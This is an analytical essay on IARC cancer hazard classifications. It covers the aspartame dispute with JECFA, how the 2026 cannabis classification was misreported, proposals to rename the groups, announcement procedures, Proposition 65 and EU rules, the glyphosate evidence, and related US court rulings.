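The usual answer is incomplete because JECFA, which looked at much the same human studies as IARC, doubted that they showed a hazard at all. It did not accept the hazard and then find the exposure too low to matter. The joint summary plays down this difference by presenting "not convincing" as JECFA's equivalent of IARC's "limited". But under IARC's rules, "limited" means that a causal interpretation is credible, whereas a committee could call evidence "not convincing" even if it found that interpretation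 far-fetched.

According to the summary, IARC and JECFA both noted the significant increases in liver cancer, and both thought that chance, bias and confounding could explain them. IARC considered diet drinks a good enough measure of aspartame intake for the years in question, while JECFA counted this measure as a weakness. JECFA also wanted one type of cancer to appear consistently across studies. IARC grades each cancer separately, so the negative results for brain cancer did not count against the evidence for liver cancer.

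The disagreement about animals was larger. JECFA found "no concern for carcinogenicity", while IARC found evidence that suggests an effect without proving it, and a minority of IARC's working group considered that evidence "sufficient". The scientific conclusions therefore differed in strength, but neither body found that aspartame causes cancer in people or claimed to have ruled it out.

### Group 2A, 2B or 3?

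The Working Group found limited evidence in all three categories (human, animal and mechanistic), and the human evidence alone was enough to put aspartame in Group 2B. Aspartame would have gone in Group 3 if the Working Group had graded the human evidence inadequate, or in Group 2A if it had graded the animal evidence sufficient.

Scientists at a US consulting firm argued in 2023 that aspartame belonged in Group 3. They objected that IARC called the three liver studies "high quality" but conceded that chance, bias or confounding might explain the findings, without explaining how both could be true. They also thought inconsistent associations from such studies should not count as limited evidence. In their view, Groups 2B and 3 should mean much the same, but the 2B label, "possibly carcinogenic", makes people think that the evidence points towards causation and that WHO disagrees with itself.

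The first objection is weak. Even the best cohort study can leave confounding as a possible explanation, because it doesn't assign diet drinks at random. IARC uses the grade "limited" for this situation. The objection about how people read the label is a fair criticism of the label, but if the Working Group chose its grades to avoid confusion, it would no longer be grading evidence.

The inconsistency is a better argument, because only one of the three studies found an association in its whole cohort, and "credible" is a matter of judgement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar judgement to the consultants. According to the National Cancer Institute, the FDA found significant shortcomings in the studies IARC relied on and disagreed that they supported Group 2B.

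Three of the seven observers in Lyon had declared paid links, directly or through their employers, with the American Beverage Association or the Calorie Control Council. Observers could not vote or lobby. One of the three, the toxicologist Susan Elmore, later told Nutrition Insight that looking only at hazard "can cause unnecessary public confusion". The article described her as an expert who had observed the review but did not mention that she was a consultant for the American Beverage Association. Her consultancy does not make her point wrong, but readers would have wanted to know about it.

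Thomas Galligan of the consumer group CSPI took the opposite view. In *Aspartame, a sweetener in Diet Coke, Diet Pepsi, and more*, he said that the finding should concern consumers, manufacturers and food safety officials.

Supporters of the Ramazzini Institute argue for a higher group. Landrigan and Straif (2021), in *Aspartame and cancer*, argued that its experiments provide evidence that aspartame causes cancer, with more tumours even at doses approaching the acceptable daily intake. Landrigan, Straif and colleagues (2025), in *Irregularities in the IARC Working Group Evaluation of Ramazzini Institute Aspartame Studies*, then objected to how the Working Group had handled those experiments. They wrote as members of the Institute's scientific advisory board, so they too have an interest. Straif is also the former head of the Monographs programme and presented its processed meat result in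 2015, so he is an unusual person to argue that an IARC classification is too low.

JECFA's independence is also open to question. Its monograph states that most of its evaluations rest on unpublished data owned by companies. Aspartame's sponsors submitted all the unpublished toxicity reports behind the original limit, along with newer ones. Outsiders cannot check these reports because they are unpublished.

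JECFA responds that its experts review the original data themselves and do not adopt the sponsors' conclusions. They also searched the literature published from 1981 to May 2023. According to the committee's report, every expert declared their interests and the secretariat found no conflicts. The report does not list the declarations, whereas IARC publishes its members' interests. EFSA has released many of the industry studies, which answers part of the criticism, and IARC found no hidden positive result when it read those studies.

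Group 2B was a defensible reading of IARC's rules in June 2023, though a narrow one. The litter problem is a good reason not to rate the evidence from the animal studies "sufficient". Reasonable panels could have disagreed about how to rate the human studies.

### Evidence and decisions since 2023

New human evidence has so far favoured the sceptics. The National Cancer Institute reports that a fourth study of diet drinks and liver cancer, published after the Lyon meeting, found no association. *A Systematic Review of Nonsugar Sweeteners and Cancer Epidemiology Studies*, published in September 2025, found a lack of high-quality evidence on sweeteners and cancer in general, as earlier reviews had. These findings make "limited" harder to defend than when there were only three liver studies, all with some positive result, though a lack of good evidence does not show that aspartame is harmless.

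Food regulators have not changed their position. On the day of the joint release, Robin May, chief scientific adviser to the UK's Food Standards Agency, said that JECFA's report supported the agency's view that aspartame is safe at permitted levels (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC and JEFCA summary on aspartame*). According to *The Safety Profile of Aspartame*, a review from April 2026, the FDA and EFSA still consider aspartame safe within the acceptable daily intake. EFSA last assessed aspartame in full in 2013. It planned to consider newer data on aspartame's safety and consumption when it re-evaluated two related sweeteners, neotame and a salt of aspartame and acesulfame (EUFIC's *In the news*).

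Better studies would do more to settle the question than another review of the existing ones. IARC and WHO have asked for cohort studies in which participants report their diet repeatedly and are followed for longer, and for randomised trials of effects on insulin and metabolism. Repeated questionnaires would reduce errors in measuring intake and help show whether people took up diet drinks before or after they became ill. The questionnaires will not make it much easier to isolate aspartame's effects, because manufacturers now usually blend it with other sweeteners.

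## How classifications are misread and how IARC announces them

On 4 December 2026, IARC announced that it had classified cannabis smoking as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Over the next four days, different news sites presented the classification as a level of risk, a measure of danger and proof that cannabis causes cancer, none of which IARC had claimed. These mistakes have different causes, so an explanation that prevents one may not prevent another.

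### Reading the groups as a ranking of danger

Miller (2026), in *WHO cancer research agency classifies marijuana smoking as probably carcinogenic*, told readers in Los Angeles that cannabis was now in the agency's "second-highest risk tier". IARC's groups are ordered by the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not by how much risk it poses. The mistake is understandable, because the groups are numbered and Group 1 looks like the top of a risk scale.

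Cannabis smoking could move up that scale without becoming any more dangerous. Israel National News (2026) quotes the Working Group as finding strong mechanistic evidence "in exposed humans", so sufficient evidence from animals could put it in Group 1.

Specialists make the same mistake. The journal article *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* (2025) describes Group 2B as third among "IARC's five categories of carcinogenic risks". The categories classify hazards, not risks, and there have been only four since IARC removed Group 4 in 2019. *Mind the uncertainties* (2026), a study of how the Swedish public perceives cancer risks, correctly explains that the groups do not show the level of risk, but it still lists Group 4.

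### Judging an agent by others in its group

Reporters often explain a group by naming other agents in it, as the newspapers did when they compared bacon with cigarettes. *ΠΟΥ* (Prifti, 2026), a report for HuffPost Greece, put cannabis smoking in "Group 2" along with red meat, very hot drinks and the human papillomavirus, although twelve types of that virus are in Group 1. The article also called the system a classification of *epikindynotita*, a Greek word that can mean dangerousness or hazardousness. Some of the confusion may therefore come from languages that lack separate everyday words for the two ideas.

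Even an accurate list of examples can mislead. In May 2011, IARC placed radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, which mobile phones emit, in Group 2B. Understanding Uncertainty, a website about statistics and risk, pointed out that newspapers could slant the story by choosing which other 2B agents to mention. Phones sounded dangerous next to DDT and exhaust fumes, and harmless next to coffee and talcum powder. Radiofrequency fields are still in 2B, but coffee has since moved to Group 3, so the reassuring comparison with coffee no longer works.

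### Taking "probably" for a probability

IARC attaches no numbers to "probably" and "possibly", but readers may supply their own. In 2014, Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi published an online survey on how people understood the mobile phone announcement. Participants mostly misunderstood both the press release's wording on how likely it was that phones cause cancer and its description of the increase in risk. They also greatly overestimated the size of the possible risk.

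The last two errors are about relative and absolute risk. The release mentioned a study in which the heaviest phone users had a 40% higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour. Suppose 5 in 1,000 people get a glioma anyway. A 40% increase would bring this to 7 in 1,000, or 0.7%. A reader who thought 40% was the chance of getting the tumour would overestimate it more than fiftyfold.

EMF Refugee (2014), a blog about electromagnetic fields, reposted a response to the survey. The response accused the researchers of ignoring newer evidence against phones and questioned whether they had disclosed all their conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest are worth asking about in any study, but the newer evidence is about whether phones cause cancer, which has little bearing on whether people understood a press release.

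*Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields* (Freudenstein, 2023) describes a later experiment that tested the effect of adding an explanation to IARC's press release. Researchers randomly allocated 629 people to three groups. One read an excerpt from the release, which implied that all sources of radiofrequency fields are possibly carcinogenic. Another read the release with an added note that IARC's assessment referred only to mobile phones. As the title indicates, the more general message made people see more risk in every source.

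This suggests that a short note can change how people react, but the note also narrowed IARC's claim. The classification covers radiofrequency fields in general, even though much of the human evidence came from phone users. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the narrower claim that the second group read.

Some reports drop the qualifying word. Israel National News ran the headline "WHO: Cannabis causes cancer" above an article that correctly explained that the classification was not conclusive proof. People who saw only the headline would have thought cannabis was a Group 1 carcinogen.

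A more careful reporter can still attach "probably" to the wrong claim. In *WHO Confirms*, Nield (2026) wrote that cannabis smoking can cause cancer "probably, in the case of testicular cancer". IARC graded the evidence for testicular cancer as limited. Its "probably" applies to cannabis smoking as a cause of cancer in general. The Working Group reached that classification by adding mechanistic evidence, such as signs of chronic inflammation, that is not specific to one organ.

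### Taking Group 3 for a clean bill of health

At the October 2025 meeting, IARC moved the weedkiller atrazine from Group 3 directly to Group 2A. Anyone who had seen the Group 3 listing shortly before might reasonably have concluded that atrazine had been tested and found safe.

A name intended to make the groups clearer could invite this misreading. In *Misleading nomenclature in the IARC Monographs Programme* (2025), López-Lázaro, a pharmacologist at the University of Seville, proposes calling Group 3 "agents with insufficient or no evidence for cancer risk in humans" to show that not every agent in the group is under suspicion. But many people will take "no evidence" to mean that an agent poses no cancer risk, when it may not have been studied.

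### Using "only a hazard" to dismiss a risk

People who know the difference between hazard and risk can misuse it. On the day IARC classified processed meat in 2015, the Canadian Meat Council stressed that IARC identifies hazards even when the risks are "very low". Alberta Farmer Express' *Cancer ‘hazard’ not a cancer ‘risk,’ meat industry cautions* (2015) reports that industry groups cautioned that the findings did not set out a cause-and-effect link between processed meats and cancer.

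This was wrong because the Working Group had judged processed meat to be an established cause of cancer. Calling it a hazard does not specify how large the risk is, so the term is not evidence that the risk is small.

The Canadian Cattlemen's Association made a better argument about red meat. It started from a 5% lifetime risk of colorectal cancer and applied the 17% increase for each 100 g eaten per day, which raised the risk by just under one percentage point. It added that Canadians ate only about 50 g of fresh red meat a day, by the industry's estimate. If red meat does cause cancer and risk rises in a straight line, eating that much would add about 4 cases per 1,000 people. The association called any such increase small, which is fair for one person, but among a million people it would mean more than 4,000 extra cases over their lifetimes.

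The association also said that IARC "has found hazards in about half of the agents it has reviewed". This is roughly true only if a Group 2B classification counts as finding a hazard. According to figures that Pearce and colleagues published that year, fewer than one in five agents were in Group 1 or 2A.

Joe Reda, president of the Canadian Meat Council, complained that IARC had not considered the benefits of meat. The criticism was odd because the council had just explained that IARC identifies hazards and does not measure risks, which it would have to do before weighing them against benefits. Reda was right, though, that someone should weigh risks against benefits before telling people what to eat.

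### Would different names help?

López-Lázaro argues that "carcinogenic to humans" makes cancer sound inevitable and proposes new names for all four groups:

| Group | Current name | Proposed name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Agents that increase cancer risk in humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Agents that probably increase cancer risk in humans |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | Agents that possibly increase cancer risk in humans |
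| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans | Agents with insufficient or no evidence for cancer risk in humans |

The main example is mesothelioma, a rare cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. About 0.9 in 100,000 Americans get it each year, or roughly 7 in 10,000 over an 80-year life. Firefighters have about twice the risk, or 14 in 10,000. IARC concluded that working as a firefighter "causes mesothelioma". López-Lázaro objects that the job does not cause it in the other 9,986 of every 10,000 firefighters, and that it would be more accurate to say the job increases the risk.

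The figures are reasonable, but they do not support the objection. If the job is responsible for the doubling, it causes about 7 of the 14 cases, and the rest would have happened anyway. It therefore causes no mesothelioma in around 9,993 of the 10,000 firefighters, which is even more than López-Lázaro counts. An agent can cause cancer in some people without causing it in most of those exposed. Most lifelong pack-a-day smokers never get lung cancer, but hardly anyone would conclude that smoking does not cause it.

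"Increases cancer risk" makes it clearer that cancer is not certain. But newspapers often use it for studies that have found only an association, so it could blur the difference between an established cause and a suspected one. It would also bring back the word "risk", which IARC removed from the title of the Monographs in 2019. "Can cause cancer in humans" would avoid both problems and is close to the Preamble's definition of a hazard.

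The proposed names might not have made much difference to the aspartame story. López-Lázaro cites the *Nature* headline "Aspartame is a possible carcinogen" as misleading. Under the proposed names, it might have been "Aspartame possibly increases cancer risk", which sounds no less alarming.

López-Lázaro would also add short labels to some agents on the list. Solar radiation would become "excessive solar radiation", and red meat would become "excessive consumption of red meat". These labels imply that some lower amount is safe, which a Working Group would have to establish from dose–response data. IARC could not determine whether there is a safe amount of processed meat. Aspartame would not get the label because people can easily replace it. The wording would therefore depend partly on how useful an agent is.

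There is a stronger case for the other label, "beneficial under certain conditions", which is for medicines. The cancer drug etoposide is in Group 1 and also on WHO's list of essential medicines. IARC could point this out without estimating anyone's risk, and it might reassure a patient who finds the drug on the same list as plutonium.

López-Lázaro thinks the present names have already done harm, because calling sunlight carcinogenic "has likely led many people to avoid sunlight". In a Swedish cohort, non-smokers who avoided the sun had a life expectancy similar to that of smokers with high sun exposure. But people in poor health may spend less time outdoors, which could explain at least part of the result. The study also doesn't show that anybody stayed inside because of IARC.

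Blunt wording may be useful when an agent has few benefits. After IARC put tanning devices in Group 1 in 2009, authorities recommended or introduced restrictions and bans, and a meta-analysis found that indoor tanning then declined. The restrictions may have contributed more to the decline than the word "carcinogenic" did, but the decline is still a reason to be careful about softening the category names.

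Researchers could test the names before IARC adopts them. *Framing effects in risk communication messages* (Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues, 2020) compared messages framed as hazard identification with messages framed as a completed risk assessment, which gives the size of the risk at a given exposure. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) studied different descriptions of uncertainty in experiments with 344 students in Germany.

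Researchers could run a similar experiment in which half the participants see a group's current name and the other half see the proposed name. They would then ask all the participants how sure scientists are that the agent causes cancer, and how many people in 1,000 would get cancer from it. They would need to ask both questions because a new name could easily improve the answers to one and worsen the answers to the other.

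### Should IARC explain how large the risk is?

New names would still leave readers without any numbers. In 2021, Stewart called on IARC to communicate its findings better so that they would do more for public health. López-Lázaro cites Stewart's article as a criticism of the Monographs for not including all four steps of a risk assessment.

Samet, Berrington de Gonzalez, Lunn and Schubauer-Berigan replied in 2022. According to López-Lázaro, who cites their commentary, the Monographs exist to identify hazards and to encourage regulators to assess the risks, a task outside the programme's scope. IARC had also begun to publish infographics and answers to frequent questions. One of the four, Schubauer-Berigan, works on the Monographs and co-wrote the explanation of hazard and risk in IARC's November 2025 newsletter.

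This is a good answer to the demand that Working Groups carry out full risk assessments, since they lack the remit and often the right experts. It is a weaker defence of the press releases. IARC could have given the baseline risk of colorectal cancer next to its 18% figure for processed meat. Cancer registries publish such baselines, and quoting one requires no extrapolation. An infographic can warn readers not to confuse hazard with risk, but they still need the baseline to decide whether to eat processed meat.

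For many agents, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk. In those cases, IARC could say so in the first few lines of its press release, before readers guess.

### The procedure for announcing a classification

The procedure that IARC and WHO use to coordinate their work also covers how they announce results. In May 2017, IARC's Governing Council and the World Health Assembly both passed resolutions calling for better coordination. IARC sent WHO a draft of the procedure that November, and the Governing Council endorsed the interim version in May 2018.

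IARC and WHO planned to update the procedure in 2023–2024 but took until 2026. IARC then asked the Governing Council to endorse the new version in May 2026. The document dates from 31 March, before the council met, and therefore records only the request. It describes three ways to announce a classification:

| Strategy | When to use it | What IARC and WHO do |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No special media interest expected | IARC publishes on its website and social media without approaching journalists |
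| Enhanced | Media interest expected, or an important public health message | IARC issues a press release or holds a press conference, after consulting WHO |
| Joint | A hazard classification and a risk assessment are both ready or nearly ready | IARC and WHO agree on messages, timing and spokespeople |

The joint strategy resembles the 2023 announcement on aspartame. It is probably the best protection against misreading, because reporters receive the hazard classification and the risk assessment together. But it requires a risk assessment to be ready at about the same time as the classification.

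For an enhanced announcement, IARC and WHO start discussing the strategy two months before the Working Group meets, and IARC starts drafting a press release a month before. IARC adds the result to the draft within seven days of the end of the meeting. WHO then has five working days to comment, and if it sends nothing, IARC assumes it is satisfied. The two organisations may brief WHO's regional offices on day 17. IARC's Director signs off the final version by day 22, and publication follows on day 24.

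Under the procedure, WHO can comment on the press release and the questions and answers, but has no part in drafting the scientific summary. This protects the Working Group's reasoning from the influence of an organisation that may already have advised governments on the same agent. WHO has more influence before the meeting, when it can ask IARC to withdraw an agent if WHO has recently assessed the risk, or is about to, and thinks an IARC evaluation would add nothing. IARC's Director makes the final decision.

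Under one instruction, announcements should affirm, where appropriate, that IARC's work is "consistent with" WHO's risk assessments. This helps when the two bodies have only answered different questions, but it could itself mislead readers when they disagree. JECFA and IARC also drew different conclusions from much the same studies of aspartame, and the joint summary played this down. Communications staff who are expected to affirm consistency may play down such disagreements again.

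The procedure mostly covers who sees a draft and when. It does not require IARC to give a baseline risk, say whether a risk estimate exists, or test the wording on a few readers.

The timetable also gives many people the result early. Before publication, embargoed material goes to WHO departments and regional offices, the Working Group, the Governing Council and outside partners. WHO may also share it with member states' missions in Geneva. The processed meat and aspartame results both leaked, and each additional recipient makes another leak more likely. The timetable has no step for responding to a leak, although that is when reporters have the classification without the explanation.

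### The cannabis announcement as a test

IARC made its cannabis announcement 24 days after the meeting, as set out in the enhanced timetable. It published its questions and answers on talc and acrylonitrile 17 days after the meeting on those two agents ended (IARC, 2024). The timing suggests that IARC expected cannabis to attract attention and followed the new procedure, or something close to it.

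IARC gave the warning that critics ask for. Reuters reported its explanation that the classifications assess whether an agent can cause cancer, not how likely this is at a particular level of use. Nield also told readers that the experts had not assessed how much cannabis smoking raises the risk, and that not everyone who smokes it will get cancer. The phrase "risk tier" and the headline that cannabis causes cancer still appeared. A few articles can't show how common these mistakes were, but they show that a correct explanation from IARC is not enough to prevent them.

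WHO had no risk assessment to publish alongside the classification. A WHO spokesperson told Reuters that non-medical cannabis use "is associated with considerable health and social harms", and that WHO had made no recommendation on medical use. Neither statement included an estimate of how likely a cannabis smoker is to develop cancer.

Even a rough illustration would have helped readers see what was missing. Suppose 4 in 1,000 men get testicular cancer and smoking cannabis every day doubles the risk. Then 1,000 men who smoke it daily would have 4 extra cases. According to Nield, between 1% and 7% of adults use cannabis daily in North America and some European countries. If 5% of men smoked it every day, daily smoking would account for just under 5% of testicular cancer cases. The doubling is invented, and the true increase could be much smaller or zero. The example also leaves out any other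 cancers that cannabis smoking might cause, including lung cancer, on which IARC wants more evidence.

Investors reacted too. Reuters reported that US-listed shares in four cannabis companies, Tilray Brands, Canopy Growth, Aurora Cannabis and Trulieve, fell by between 1% and 7%. One fall in share prices is weak evidence that investors mistook a hazard for a large risk, since they may have expected stricter rules or fewer customers, and a hazard classification can lead to either even when the risk turns out to be small. It is harder to see why the classification should affect sales of products that IARC did not evaluate, such as the vapes that Trulieve sells alongside smokable cannabis.

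## What regulators and courts do with a hazard classification

The investors who sold cannabis shares in December 2026 may have been guessing what governments would do next. IARC's Preamble states that identifying a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health". Under the Preamble, a government can act directly on the hazard finding or carry out a risk assessment and act on the result.

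### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, combines the two approaches. The state must publish a list of chemicals "known to the state of California to cause cancer", and the list draws directly on IARC's classifications. Chemicals in Groups 1 and 2A generally go on the list, as do chemicals in Group 2B with sufficient evidence of cancer in animals. Aspartame is in Group 2B with only limited animal evidence, so it does not qualify by this route.

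A business with at least ten employees must warn people before it exposes them to a listed chemical. It is exempt if the exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer among 100,000 people exposed every day for 70 years. For some chemicals, the state has calculated the daily intake that matches this risk. For glyphosate, the weedkiller that IARC placed in Group 2A in 2015, that intake is 1,100 micrograms.

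The limit of one extra cancer per 100,000 people is strict. Eating 50 g of processed meat a day causes an estimated 900 extra cancers per 100,000 people, so a chemical that caused as many would exceed the limit 900 times. If all 39 million Californians took in a chemical at exactly the limit, it would cause 390 cancers in 70 years, or five to six a year.

Schachtman (2026), in *IARC's Precautionary Science*, objects that IARC's classifications trigger Proposition 65 warnings "regardless of actual exposure risk". This overlooks the exemption for low exposures, but a business has to prove that the exposure is low enough, and private groups can sue if they disagree. So a cautious company may well find it cheaper to print a warning than to measure the exposure. Shoppers then see the same warning whether the risk is large, tiny or unmeasured.

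### European rules based on hazard class

The European Union's pesticide law of 2009 relies much more on the hazard finding. EU law sorts carcinogens into category 1A (known to cause cancer in humans), 1B (presumed to, mostly from animal evidence) and 2 (suspected). Regulators cannot approve a pesticide ingredient in 1A or 1B unless people's exposure to it is negligible, for example because farmers use it only in closed systems. They do not first estimate how many cancers it would cause. EU law also bans carcinogens from cosmetics by hazard class, with some exceptions.

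The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) reviews the evidence for the EU itself, under criteria similar to IARC's, rather than simply adopting IARC's groups. If ECHA had agreed with IARC that glyphosate causes cancer in animals, it would probably have had to put glyphosate in category 1B. Farmers could then no longer have used it, because the EU allows pesticides in that category only where human exposure is negligible, such as in closed systems, and fields are sprayed in the open.

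Under a rule like this, manufacturers, farmers and campaigners have to dispute the classification itself, arguing over evidence such as tumours in mice, when they might otherwise have argued about doses and benefits.

### What IARC and the regulators concluded about glyphosate

Glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto began selling as Roundup in 1974, is now the most widely used weedkiller in the world. American farms used about 280 million pounds of it a year between 2012 and 2018, according to the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS). Workers who make or spray it are exposed to the most, while most other people take in smaller amounts, partly through food.

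The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed its classification of glyphosate long before IARC evaluated the chemical. Aidala, Burchi and Hansen (2026), in *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell*, recount that EPA called it a possible human carcinogen in a 1985 review. The agency's scientific advisers found the data equivocal, and after another animal study EPA reclassified it as showing evidence of non-carcinogenicity. Every EPA review since 1991 has found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer in people who follow the label.

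In 2015, IARC's Working Group found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma in humans, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. The table compares these findings with three later ones, using FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026).

| Body | Question | Tumours in rats and mice | Genetic damage | Conclusion |
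|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can it cause cancer at any exposure? | Sufficient evidence | Strong evidence | Probably carcinogenic |
| FAO/WHO pesticide panel, 2016 | Do residues in food pose a cancer risk? | None in rats; possible in mice at very high doses | None in mammals exposed by mouth | Unlikely to pose a risk through diet |
| EPA, 2017 | Is it likely to cause cancer in humans? | None caused by glyphosate | No mutations when swallowed | Not likely |
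| ECHA, 2022 | Is it a carcinogen under EU law? | Not convincing | No mutations | No cancer classification |

The difference between hazard and risk explains only some of the disagreement with IARC over glyphosate, though it is often used to explain all of it. The FAO/WHO panel did assess risk. It considered only exposure through food and could accept that huge doses might harm mice. But ECHA assessed the hazard, as IARC had, and reached the opposite conclusion. EPA also rejected the evidence for a hazard, so it didn't need to argue that people's exposure was too low to matter.

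### Why they read the evidence differently

IARC and the regulators reached different conclusions about glyphosate partly because they had different studies. IARC uses only public data, whereas the regulators and the FAO/WHO panel also had unpublished company studies. David Eastmond, a toxicologist on that panel, told FactCheck.org that the panel gave most weight to tests of glyphosate taken by mouth and found these "pretty overwhelmingly negative" for genetic damage. IARC's remit also covers other routes of exposure, such as spray on the skin.

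IARC and EPA also disagreed about the same mouse studies of glyphosate. IARC cited a rare kidney cancer and blood-vessel cancers in male mice. EPA dismissed the kidney tumours partly because a re-examination of the tissue had found another tumour among the untreated mice. Some scientists also argued that IARC had not allowed for the number of comparisons. If researchers test 20 unrelated tumour types and the chemical affects none of them, the chance that at least one result will look significant at the usual 5% level is still 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

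ECHA accepted that rare kidney tumours had increased in some male mice but thought they had little relevance to humans because the doses were so high. Under IARC's definition, an agent that causes cancer only at a very high dose is still a hazard. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much weight, if any, dose should have in identifying hazards.

The human studies conflict as well. Most of the half-dozen that IARC had in 2015 showed some association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Many were small case–control studies that relied on people's memories, and some did not account for other pesticides. In the Agricultural Health Study, researchers avoided relying on distant memories by asking licensed pesticide users about their pesticide use and then following them for years. The study's 2018 update, which covered more than 54,000 people, found no association with any cancer.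 Acute myeloid leukaemia was more common in the most heavily exposed farmers, but chance could explain this.

Luoping Zhang and colleagues combined the studies in 2019 and found a 41% higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the groups with the highest exposure. If the lifetime risk is 2%, close to the American figure, that would mean about 8 extra cases per 1,000 heavy users. EPA questioned the focus on those groups, and Zhang answered that a carcinogen should show its effect most clearly where exposure is greatest. That is a sensible reason, but the largest study should then have found more lymphoma at higher exposures, and it didn't.

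The Agricultural Health Study is the best human evidence on glyphosate so far, but it can't rule out a modest effect because farmers could only estimate how much they sprayed. A new Working Group might grade the human evidence inadequate. Under the current rules, glyphosate could still stay in Group 2A if the animal evidence remained sufficient and the Working Group found strong mechanistic evidence in human cells.

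### New studies, and two readings of one review

In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, whose aspartame experiments had divided IARC's Working Group, published *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate*. The researchers gave rats glyphosate or glyphosate-based weedkillers from before birth, at doses that included the EU's acceptable daily intake, and found more cancers of several kinds. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment replied that earlier studies had used far higher doses without getting such results. The toxicologist Alan Boobis, who led the FAO/WHO panel, told FactCheck.org that the Institute had been reluctant to let outsiders examine its raw data and tissue slides. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that ECHA reviewed the experiment and kept its 2022 conclusion.

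In November 2026 NIEHS released two systematic reviews of glyphosate and cancer, with a summary. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) said the findings matched IARC's, while the blogger Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) concluded that they matched EPA's.

The passages that Health Nerd quotes are closer to IARC's position. NIEHS found a positive association with cancers of the blood and lymphatic system but could not reasonably rule out chance, which is almost the Preamble's definition of "limited" evidence. It also wrote that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", whereas EPA calls this unlikely. Sceptics can fairly point out, though, that the effects were generally small and that studies did not always repeat them. NIEHS gave no formal grade; according to its *Protocol Development*, the team had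 planned to assign one but dropped that step.

EPA is still reassessing glyphosate. In August 2026 it expected to finish a new human health risk assessment by the end of the year (EPA, 2026). A month later, when it agreed with the Department of Health and Human Services to widen the evidence, the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026). The EU renewed its approval for ten years in 2023. Britain has extended its approval to 29 December 2027 while it consults on a draft assessment, according to HSE's *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026).

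### Glyphosate in front of juries

After IARC's classification, thousands of Americans with non-Hodgkin lymphoma sued Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. In the first trial, that same year, a San Francisco jury awarded the school groundskeeper Dewayne Johnson $289 million, which the courts later cut to about $20 million. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), by the law professor Michael Herz in The Regulatory Review, counts a dozen juries that found Roundup had caused a plaintiff's cancer. Monsanto won other trials. By July 2026 it had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion.

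These juries had to decide something IARC never assessed, namely whether glyphosate caused one person's illness. If an exposure really does raise a risk, the chance that it was responsible for an exposed person's cancer is roughly:

chance = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

For Zhang's heavy users the relative risk (RR) is 1.41, so the chance that the product caused an affected user's harm is (RR − 1) ÷ RR, which is 0.41 ÷ 1.41, or 29%. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, and on this formula alone that requires an RR above 2.

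The formula is only a guide, because it misses people who would have developed the cancer anyway but fell ill sooner because of the exposure. Plaintiffs' experts also cited individual studies with relative risks above 2 for frequent users, and tried to rule out other causes in the patient. Still, an agent can belong in Group 2A, or even Group 1, when it probably did not cause most of the cancers in the people exposed to it, so a lawyer who presents the classification as proof that the agent caused a client's cancer is misusing it.

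### Two rulings from the Ninth Circuit

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has ruled against both EPA and California on glyphosate.

The first case began after EPA issued an interim decision in early 2020. According to *The carcinogenic classification of glyphosate faces new pressure* (2026), EPA found "no risks of concern to human health" if people follow the label, and an environmental group challenged this in court. In June 2022 the judges threw out the human health part of the decision. EPA had departed from its own guidelines for assessing carcinogens. It had also written that it could not reach a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma, which was inconsistent with its finding that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer.

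The second case was about Proposition 65. California listed glyphosate in 2017 because of IARC's classification, which meant businesses would have to warn customers about it. EPA responded in 2019 that it would not approve labels describing glyphosate as known to cause cancer. In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the warning violated companies' right to free speech. A state can require a business to print facts, but the judges found that this warning was not "purely factual and uncontroversial".

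The two rulings are compatible. One held that EPA had not justified its claim that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, and the other that California could not make companies tell customers it is known to cause cancer. The word "known" was a large part of California's problem, because IARC had written "probably" and the state's standard wording made a 2A classification sound like Group 1.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

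John Durnell of Missouri had used Roundup for about twenty years when he was diagnosed with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him about cancer. Monsanto appealed, arguing that federal law did not allow it to add a warning. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto, seven to two.

The federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. The majority reasoned that a verdict that Monsanto should have included one would impose an additional requirement, so the law blocks the claim. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, replied that federal and state law both require adequate warnings on the label. They saw EPA's approval as only a judgement that the label was adequate, which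 a court could later find mistaken.

Aidala and colleagues point out that the Court in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* decided who has the authority to require a warning, not whether glyphosate causes cancer. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell Common Sense Sound Science Prevail at Last* (2026) welcomed the ruling as a victory for science, and the opinion does mention that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the EU agree with EPA.

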